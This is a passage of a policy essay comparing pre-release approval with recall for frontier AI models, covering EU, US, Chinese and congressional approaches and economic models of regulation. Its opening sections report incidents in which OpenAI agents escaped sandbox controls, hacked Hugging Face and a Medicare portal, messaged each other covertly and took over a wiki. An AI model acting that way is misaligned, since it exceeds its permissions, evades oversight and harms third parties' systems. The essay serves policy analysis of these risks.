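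OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, so the known damage was small. But because of the delay, Services Australia did not know for nearly three months about a security flaw that another attacker could have used.

### Linking the harm to a model

Services Australia needed OpenAI to tell it about the breach, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered a break-in to its systems itself in July 2026. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. The models had escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test of their hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

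OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Its records therefore let it make the connection quickly once somebody looked. But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

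OpenAI had had some of the evidence for weeks. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant the team's observations were. NHTSA had failed similarly over the General Motors ignition switch, when it had the state trooper's explanation on file but did not act on it.

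Published cases cannot show how often models misbehave, because they include only what developers found and chose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 24 of them from public sources, and 21 of those 24 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A company that searches thoroughly for misbehavior and publishes what it finds can therefore appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

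### Models that never go on sale

A recall power limited to released products would have missed much of this harm, and so would a rule requiring approval before release. An internal agent broke into the Medicare portal, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage to Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six cases OpenAI published on 16 September involved unreleased models or training runs.

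OpenAI carried out something like an internal recall after the Hugging Face attack. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed some of its largest training runs and later blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing. On another occasion, it paused internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, a step Mowshowitz praised.

Withdrawing a model from internal use causes relatively little disruption because no customers lose a service. But the company has to start the withdrawal itself, since a government cannot order the withdrawal of a model it does not know exists. To prevent this kind of harm, a regulator would need to know about powerful models while the developer was still training and testing them.

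### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a model stops it from causing more harm but does not undo the harm it has already done. Some damage can be repaired if records show exactly what happened. A company can replace stolen passwords, restore deleted files from a backup and sometimes refund a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, highlighted a report that an AI assistant had removed a customer from a gym's waiting list to get its own user into a class. The assistant could not reverse the change, though the gym's staff presumably could.

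Leaked information is harder to contain. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete the dataset, but someone might already have downloaded it. If a model gives someone usable instructions for making a pathogen, switching the model off does not take the instructions back. No remedy can help a person who has already died after following a chatbot's advice.

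Some harm may also continue after the model is recalled. Programmers may have put faulty code written by the model into thousands of other products, each of which may need its own recall. The developer could search its records for customers who received the code, but it may not know where they used it.

### Downloaded and stolen weights

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the official download and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy, so officials could not calculate the recall's completion rate. Anyone who keeps a copy can also make any number of new ones, which the owner of an unrepaired car cannot do.

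How much an incomplete recall matters depends on the fault. If a model gives unreliable medical advice, most users will want the corrected version, and a recall that reaches 99% of them will prevent nearly all the harm. If a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, the attackers have a strong reason to keep the old version. A recall that reached everyone else would leave most of the danger in place and could take a useful tool from defenders.

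After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar capabilities. OpenAI's response relied on restricting access to the weights, which would be impossible for a model that the public had already downloaded.

A stolen model poses a different problem because the thief will probably keep it secret. Researchers can study an open-weight model and prepare defences, but outsiders may not know that a stolen one is in use. Police might seize the copies from a criminal within their reach, but they have little hope of seizing them from a foreign government. Switching off the developer's hosted version would cut off honest customers without stopping the thief's copy.

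### Faster reporting

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That process might help a warning like the one in May reach the right people.

Voluntary reporting still lets a company decide what the public learns. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A legal duty to report would make it harder for companies to keep such incidents quiet.

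A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. A limit of five working days, like the one for American carmakers, would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email to Services Australia. It would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, because the limit would have applied only once OpenAI discovered the breach. To discover breaches faster, companies need to monitor their agents as they work.

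OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and testing for misbehaviour. The most recent of its 19 published cases happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. One quick disclosure is encouraging, but it does not show how many incidents the monitoring still misses. Governments also need an office that is always staffed to receive reports and knows whom to alert.

### Keeping an earlier version

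OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version of GPT-4o quickly because it still had the previous version and could switch users back to it. A regulator could require every developer to keep a tested earlier version and practise returning to it. In a recall, users would then lose some quality instead of the whole service, so a developer or regulator could justify acting on weaker evidence.

Rolling back to an older version only works if that version does not have the same fault. Returning to the previous GPT-4o removed the extra flattery that the update had introduced. A rollback would not help with a safeguard weakness that every version shares, which is close to what Anthropic said about the flaws in Fable 5. The older version also has to work with the tools and data that customers have added since. Developers would need to test this regularly and keep enough computing capacity available for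 the switch.

### Controlling the computers that run open models

If an open-weight model were dangerous, a government could order download sites to remove it and companies that provide computing power to stop running it. The largest models need many expensive chips, and most people who use them rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model. The Commerce Department took a step toward this in June, when it applied export controls to access to AI models as well as to the models themselves. Mayer Brown warned that this created uncertainty for cloud-computing companies.

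A hosting company can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned model by comparing its files with the original's. But further training changes the weights, so a modified copy no longer matches, and the company might have to inspect customers' work to identify it. That would be a serious intrusion for customers who handle medical records or trade secrets on rented computers. Hosting companies in other countries could also ignore the recall order.

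Such controls would still reduce casual use and make large-scale misuse more expensive. They would do little about people who own enough chips, or about smaller models that run on an ordinary computer. As chips improve and programmers find ways to run models with less memory, more people will be able to run a given model without renting computing power. An order to hosting companies would therefore work best soon after release, when officials are likely to have the least evidence of harm.

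## Which approach do AI laws follow now?

The European Union and three American states let developers assess the risks of their own frontier models. China requires companies to pass a government review before they open a chatbot to the public. The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, but since June 2026 it has vetted some of them before release, under rules it has not published.

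### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build on them. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

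Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can release the model without any authority's approval. This is self-certification, but against a vaguer standard than carmakers face. An American manufacturer certifies that the roof of a typical family car will bear three times the car's weight, which any laboratory with the right press can check, whereas an AI developer must judge for itself how much risk is acceptable.

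Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, tests its models against them, and in most cases brings in outside evaluators. It sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the day of release. NHTSA gets no such report before a new car goes on sale. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to review or approve the report.

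The code also requires developers to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. This period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents and to evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

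These powers are more like NHTSA's than a European car authority's, because the Commission has to find dangerous models among those already in use. Its fines could be much larger than NHTSA's. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, whereas the limit Congress set in 2015 for a series of recall violations was $105 million.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Unreleased models caused most of the harm in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, so this exclusion could leave the Commission with little power over similar cases. However, a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's computers might struggle to persuade a court that this was only testing.

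### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires a more formal procedure, called conformity assessment, for AI systems with certain high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Before sale, the maker must check its system and quality controls against the Act's requirements, prepare technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, a label also used on products such as toys and lifts. For most of these uses, the maker does all this itself.

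The main exception among these uses is biometric identification, where makers need an outside body to examine the system unless they fully follow official technical standards. AI that performs a safety function in a medical device or another regulated product goes through whatever outside examination the product already needs. For cars, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the type-approval regulation, so an authority must still approve a car that contains AI before it is sold.

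A maker that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker described in the original assessment don't require a new one. The UN rules for car software similarly depend on judging which updates are significant.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Once they apply, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants will have to follow a more formal procedure before sale than the developer of the frontier model inside it.

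### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model no later than the model's release.

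Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which carmakers have no reason to do for prototypes on a private track. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

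California's SB 53 relies on self-certification but doesn't give the state power to order a model off the market. A developer breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks or ignores its own framework, but not simply by releasing a dangerous model. A developer can also limit its obligations by promising little in its framework.

Supporters of SB 53 see it partly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence for officials to check. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and decide how to sort through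 incident reports. NHTSA failed to spot the General Motors ignition switch defect in its own files, which suggests that this work is essential.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

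### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Federal officials began testing frontier models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones with the Commerce Department in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

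On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI security. It directs agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the order explicitly does not require licensing.

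Within weeks, however, the government was influencing which models the public could use. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

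The White House presented its finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that these companies agreed to the framework, but that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy that they could not see it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

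Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to the technology news site The Information.

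Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public. If so, it leaves out open-weight models, the ones officials most need to examine before release because nobody can recall them afterward.

Since then, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has also asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

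### Is the federal system a form of licensing?

Companies take part in the arrangement voluntarily, and no federal statute makes it illegal to release a model without the government's agreement. On paper, therefore, it is neither a licensing system nor a formal approval process. Conner nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress argues similarly that the GPT-5.6 episode formalised government approval of frontier models.

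But a developer that saw Anthropic lose two models in one day has a strong reason to treat an official request as an order. OpenAI delayed a commercially important launch at officials' request and waited for their agreement before proceeding. For the few companies involved, such requests work much like pre-market approval.

But it lacks most of what makes approval predictable. A European carmaker knows which tests its car must pass, and an authority that refuses approval must explain why and tell the company how to appeal. An AI developer outside the August meeting may not know whether the framework covers its model. Officials who never publish their criteria can tighten them after an alarming test result, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. They can also relax them for a favoured company, and outsiders would have no way to tell. False approvals and false rejections are both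 hard to detect when the public does not know what the government examined or decided.

### China's review before launch

China comes closest to type approval for AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech.

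A company normally goes through these steps before launch:

1. It assesses its training data and the model's answers against official requirements, or hires an outside organisation to do so.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model and ask for changes.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC for a further review.
4. If the national office accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

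China's official term is "filing" rather than "licence", but a company must complete the filing before it can lawfully open its chatbot to the public. A company that builds a service on a model already on the list has a simpler registration with its local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

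The requirements are unusually specific. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. They include content that threatens the state or "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. The tests have numerical pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample for manual checks or refusal tests | Pass mark |
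|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test checks that the model doesn't refuse acceptable questions, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly on safety. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 risky questions and still pass. The tests can catch a model that often says things the government forbids, but they are far too small to rule out rare failures. They were also written for chatbots, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would break into a computer network.

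The rules cover only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not have required a review of an internal agent like the one that breached Medicare's portal. A developer that publishes its model's weights without running a chatbot may also avoid the filing, even though releasing weights is much harder to undo than launching a chatbot.

The CAC also has powers after launch. Authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and a company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. China therefore combines approval with later correction, as Europe does for cars, but its examiners concentrate on a model's output.

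| Regime | Who attests | When the state can act | What the examiner judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developer | Mainly after release | The developer's risk management, and the model if the Commission evaluates it |
| EU, high-risk systems | Maker for most listed uses; outside bodies for some biometric systems and regulated products | Mainly after sale | One system and the maker's quality controls |
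| California | Developer | After a violation, through penalties | Whether the developer follows its framework and reports honestly |
| US federal practice | Developer and federal officials, under unpublished rules | Before release by agreement; afterwards through export controls | Selected models |
| China | Company, then the regulator | Before public launch and afterwards | A service's training data and answers |

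### The FRONTIER Act

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in public draft by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce training and international standards. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Lori Trahan agreed to join him partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

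Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would not require approval before release, but large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and pay for annual audits. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

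These organisations would resemble the technical services that test European cars, and developers would likewise choose and pay them. But the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), guards more strongly against leniency. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make, which gives it a reason to document the problems it finds.

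The verifiers would mainly judge the developer's methods and precautions rather than certify each model. They could not block a release themselves, but if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

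The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls for that purpose in June, though officials might have given a different reason. The government would also have to state the basis for each order and what the developer must do to end it, neither of which Anthropic's customers and rivals learned in June.

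The emergency power covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The faulty General Motors ignition switch killed more than 100 people, but it would not meet this definition because the deaths occurred in many separate crashes. A model that contributed to suicides one at a time would also fall outside it, however many people died.

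The definition of a frontier model may also become outdated. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and some could fall below the threshold.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version, aimed at laws like California's, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. The bill still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

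### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Independent verification organisations would test the models, so officials would probably rely on private laboratories, as European car authorities do.

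The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Evaluators could have tested the agent behind the Medicare breach before it went online, though they might have missed the danger. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

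The bill would also let officials require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues believe this would effectively allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. No vehicle regulator has comparable power over how quickly a carmaker may improve its products.

| Bill | Approval before release | Who would test | Power to stop a model |
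|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk, in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal standards and tests, with power to block | Government evaluators | Blocking a release; emergency orders |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. Liability might deter carelessness better than small fines, but the victim would still have to trace the attack to a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the main rules and $10 million for defying an emergency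 order.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Beyer as saying that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

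Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. In September they were considering whether to require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and whether to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Unlike the three published proposals, their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

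None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Have Europe and America swapped approaches?

Europe approves cars before sale but lets developers of frontier AI models assess themselves. The United States checks some AI models before release, though it lets carmakers certify their own cars. The European Commission can investigate and fine AI developers and order a recall, much as the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, can for cars, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. The Commission learns more before or at release than NHTSA does, because developers must notify it of their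 largest models and those that sign the EU's code of practice send it a safety report.

The American half of the swap describes what a few companies have done since June 2026, not a legal requirement. State laws follow self-certification, and Congress has not required approval. A new president could drop the federal framework without changing any statute, whereas American carmakers have worked under the same basic law since 1966. China requires official approval for both new cars and public chatbots, so it has not swapped approaches.

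Europe probably made its choice partly because type approval needs agreed tests, and no authority had reliable ones for frontier models when the EU wrote the AI Act. It was easier for lawmakers to require developers to look for risks than to specify what a safe model would score. The US federal government had no better tests, but it was urgently worried about hacking and could use existing national security powers without waiting for Congress.

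The leading Western developers are also American, so US officials may see a model before European ones do. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office could be assessing a model that Europeans already use, after US officials have spent up to 30 days examining it.

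## When does theory favour approving first over withdrawing later?

Economists have asked which rule would do the most good if a government were not limited to its existing legal powers and tests. Their models help show how much permanent harm a product must threaten, and how well tests must detect that harm, before pre-market approval is worth the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model that has a 5% chance of being harmful. A good model yields benefits of 10 a month for 24 months, until a newer model replaces it. A harmful model costs society 100 a month for three months, until the authorities withdraw it. It also does irreversible harm, K. The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be millions of dollars.

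If the developer releases the AI model at once, the expected value has two parts:

- A good one is worth 10 × 24 = 240, which contributes 0.95 × 240 = 228.
- A harmful one costs 100 × 3 + K, which subtracts 0.05 × (300 + K) = 15 + 0.05K.

Releasing first is therefore worth 213 − 0.05K.

Now suppose that an authority must approve the AI model before release. Its tests take three of the 24 months and block 60% of harmful models and 10% of good ones.

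- A good one that passes is worth 10 × 21 = 210, which contributes 0.95 × 0.9 × 210 = 179.55.
- A harmful one slips through 40% of the time, which subtracts 0.05 × 0.4 × (300 + K) = 6 + 0.02K.

Approval is therefore worth 173.55 − 0.02K. It beats releasing first when 0.03K is more than 39.45, so K must exceed 1,315, about five and a half times the value of a good model.

The threshold is high because approval gives up large benefits even when it works. Delay loses 28.5 on average and wrongly blocking models loses another 19.95, while the tests prevent only 9 of reversible harm. To justify approval, the tests must prevent enough irreversible harm to make up the remaining 39.45.

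Weaker tests raise the threshold. If they block only 20% of harmful models, the other 80% pass and approval is worth 179.55 − 0.04 × (300 + K), or 167.55 − 0.04K. Approval then reduces the expected loss from K by only 0.01K compared with recall. This reduction must exceed the 45.45 gap between the two options' values before K is counted, so approval is better only if K exceeds 4,545.

Less effective withdrawal lowers it. Suppose again that the tests block 60%, but withdrawal reaches only 62% of copies, the average repair rate for major carmakers' recalls. The other 38% keep costing 38 a month until the 24 months end. A harmful model released at once then costs 300 + (38 × 21) + K = 1,098 + K. A harmful model that is approved does damage for three fewer months, so it costs 300 + (38 × 18) + K = 984 + K. Multiplying these costs by 0.05 and 0.02 respectively gives the values in the third row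 of the table.

| Assumptions | Release first | Approval first | Approval wins when K exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests block 60%; withdrawal reaches every copy | 213 − 0.05K | 173.55 − 0.02K | 1,315 |
| Tests block 20%; withdrawal reaches every copy | 213 − 0.05K | 167.55 − 0.04K | 4,545 |
| Tests block 60%; withdrawal reaches 62% | 173.1 − 0.05K | 159.87 − 0.02K | 441 |
| Tests block 20%; withdrawal reaches 62% | 173.1 − 0.05K | 140.19 − 0.04K | 3,291 |

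The last row is probably closest to an open-weight model, because testers can miss dangerous abilities and nobody can delete the copies. With these numbers, weak tests matter more than weak recall, so an authority that can't recall a model still needs reasonably good tests to justify making developers wait.

### When to stop testing

The example fixes the length of the tests and the date of withdrawal. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) lets both depend on the evidence. The model centres on q, the probability that a product is good given everything known so far. Tests before release cost money and can raise or lower q. Experience with the product after release continues to change it.

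They first work out what an ideal planner, who controls every decision and cares about everyone's welfare, would do. The planner uses three thresholds:

1. If q falls to *s*\* during testing, the planner abandons the product.
2. If q rises to *S*\*, the planner releases it.
3. If q later falls to *z*\*, the planner withdraws it.

The withdrawal threshold lies between the other two, so a product needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there. The planner may keep testing a product that looks too risky to sell, because testing costs less than the public harm from selling it.

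The planner withdraws a product when the odds that it is good fall to:

*z*\* ÷ (1 − *z*\*) = (monthly cost of a harmful product ÷ monthly benefit of a good one) × *m*

Here *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as evidence arrives faster. In the example, the ratio is 100 ÷ 10. If the planner learned nothing from sales, *m* would be 1 and the planner would withdraw at odds of 10 to 1, when q is 91% and expected benefits just equal expected costs. If learning were fast enough to make *m* equal 0.2, the planner would wait until the odds fell to 2 to 1, when q is 67%. Between those two points, the planner accepts expected losses because the product may turn out to be good.

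### Why approval should be lenient

In practice a firm pays for the tests and decides when to give up. Henry and colleagues assume that the firm earns as much from a harmful product as from a good one, because customers cannot tell them apart. Without regulation, such a firm would release its product immediately and never withdraw it. This assumption is too pessimistic about AI developers, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o without being ordered to. But it fits harms that customers do not notice or that fall on other people.

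The regulator controls approval and withdrawal, but cannot make the firm continue testing. If the public would gain much more from a good product than the firm would, the firm abandons doubtful products too early. The regulator can encourage it to keep testing by making approval slightly easier and withdrawal slightly less likely. Small departures from the ideal thresholds do society very little harm, while the extra testing brings a larger gain. Henry and colleagues therefore conclude that approval in this case should be lenient, meaning easier to obtain than it would be if the regulator also controlled testing.

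The argument reverses when the firm captures most of the benefit itself. It then keeps testing products that a planner would abandon, because it would profit from approval without bearing the harm. Henry and colleagues would use liability to discourage this and keep approval at the ideal threshold. But if the regulator cannot rely on liability, their analysis implies that it should set a stricter threshold. This could matter for AI, because victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular model and a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

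Henry and colleagues cite American aviation as an example of leniency. Auditors reported in 2015 that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. This is weak support for the theory, because regulators may also be lenient when the industry has influenced them, and officials had to ground Boeing's 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

### Does leniency survive irreversible harm?

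In the main version of Henry and colleagues' theory, the planner's gains and losses stop when the product is withdrawn. This version therefore leaves out lasting harm, such as the harm from a leaked recipe for a pathogen.

Henry and colleagues model a closer case in an appendix, where a harmful product eventually causes one large loss. The loss reveals that the product is harmful, and the regulator withdraws it immediately. They prove that approval should still be lenient if the public benefits are large enough.

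However, "lenient" only means below the ideal threshold, and irreversible harm raises that threshold. In the worked example, if no tests were available, releasing an AI model would be worthwhile only if q exceeded (300 + K) ÷ (540 + K). This threshold is 56% with no irreversible harm, 87% when K is 1,315, and 98% when K is 10,000. A regulator could set its threshold slightly below 98% and still demand far more evidence than for a product whose harm ends on withdrawal. The result therefore still holds when harm is irreversible, but it does not justify approving dangerous products easily.

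Henry and colleagues also assume that testing costs money but hurts nobody outside the firm. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during testing and internal use, so encouraging a developer to test for longer may carry risks that are missing from their theory.

### When withdrawal is expensive

Even when withdrawal is possible, it may disrupt the people who use the product. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies a regulator that can reverse its decision at a cost, k. K in the example is damage that has already happened, whereas k is the cost of stopping further damage, and the regulator incurs it only by withdrawing the product.

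Their key assumption is that the regulator discovers a product's effects only if the firm releases it. They find that the regulator should block the product at the start only if it is harmful on average and k is above a certain level. When reversal is easy, it can make sense to allow a product that would probably do harm, because the regulator can withdraw it if it proves harmful and keep the benefits if it proves beneficial.

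Suppose a service is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a loss of 20 in its first period, with twice as much at stake in the second. The average first-period result is a loss of 5. A good service then brings another 20, while a harmful one loses another 40 unless the regulator withdraws it, which causes a loss of k instead. Release is therefore worth −5 + (½ × 20) − (½ × k), or 5 − k/2, so the regulator should allow it only if k is below 10. If k is 25, the regulator should block the service at the start. But if the service is already in use and proves harmful, withdrawing it is still better, because it loses 25 rather than 40.

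Ottaviani and Wickelgren conclude that a regulator should never block a product that is beneficial on average, because they assume the regulator learns nothing by blocking it. In the worked example, the regulator does learn from tests. If K is 2,000, releasing first is worth 113, so the AI model is beneficial on average, yet approval is worth 133.55. A regulator with useful tests can therefore have good reason to delay a product it expects to be beneficial.

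A firm can also deliberately raise the cost of withdrawal, k. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm that chooses k sets it higher than is best for society, because the regulator is then less likely to reverse the approval. They suggest that Facebook made a later break-up more expensive by integrating its platform with WhatsApp, which it had bought with regulators' approval. An AI developer could do the same by encouraging hospitals or banks to build essential services around its model. Publishing the model's weights makes k effectively infinite.

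The threat of reversal can also deter firms from releasing useful products. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator may do better to promise in advance not to review an approved product, or to compensate the firm if it reverses the approval. A promise never to review would be reckless for an AI model whose worst effects might appear late. With compensation, the regulator would keep the power to withdraw approval, but taxpayers would have to pay developers whose products had done harm.

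### Does waiting teach us anything?

Economists disagree about whether society should adopt AI slowly or quickly, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time whether or not it adopts the technology. Under this assumption, waiting lets people learn more while facing less danger. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

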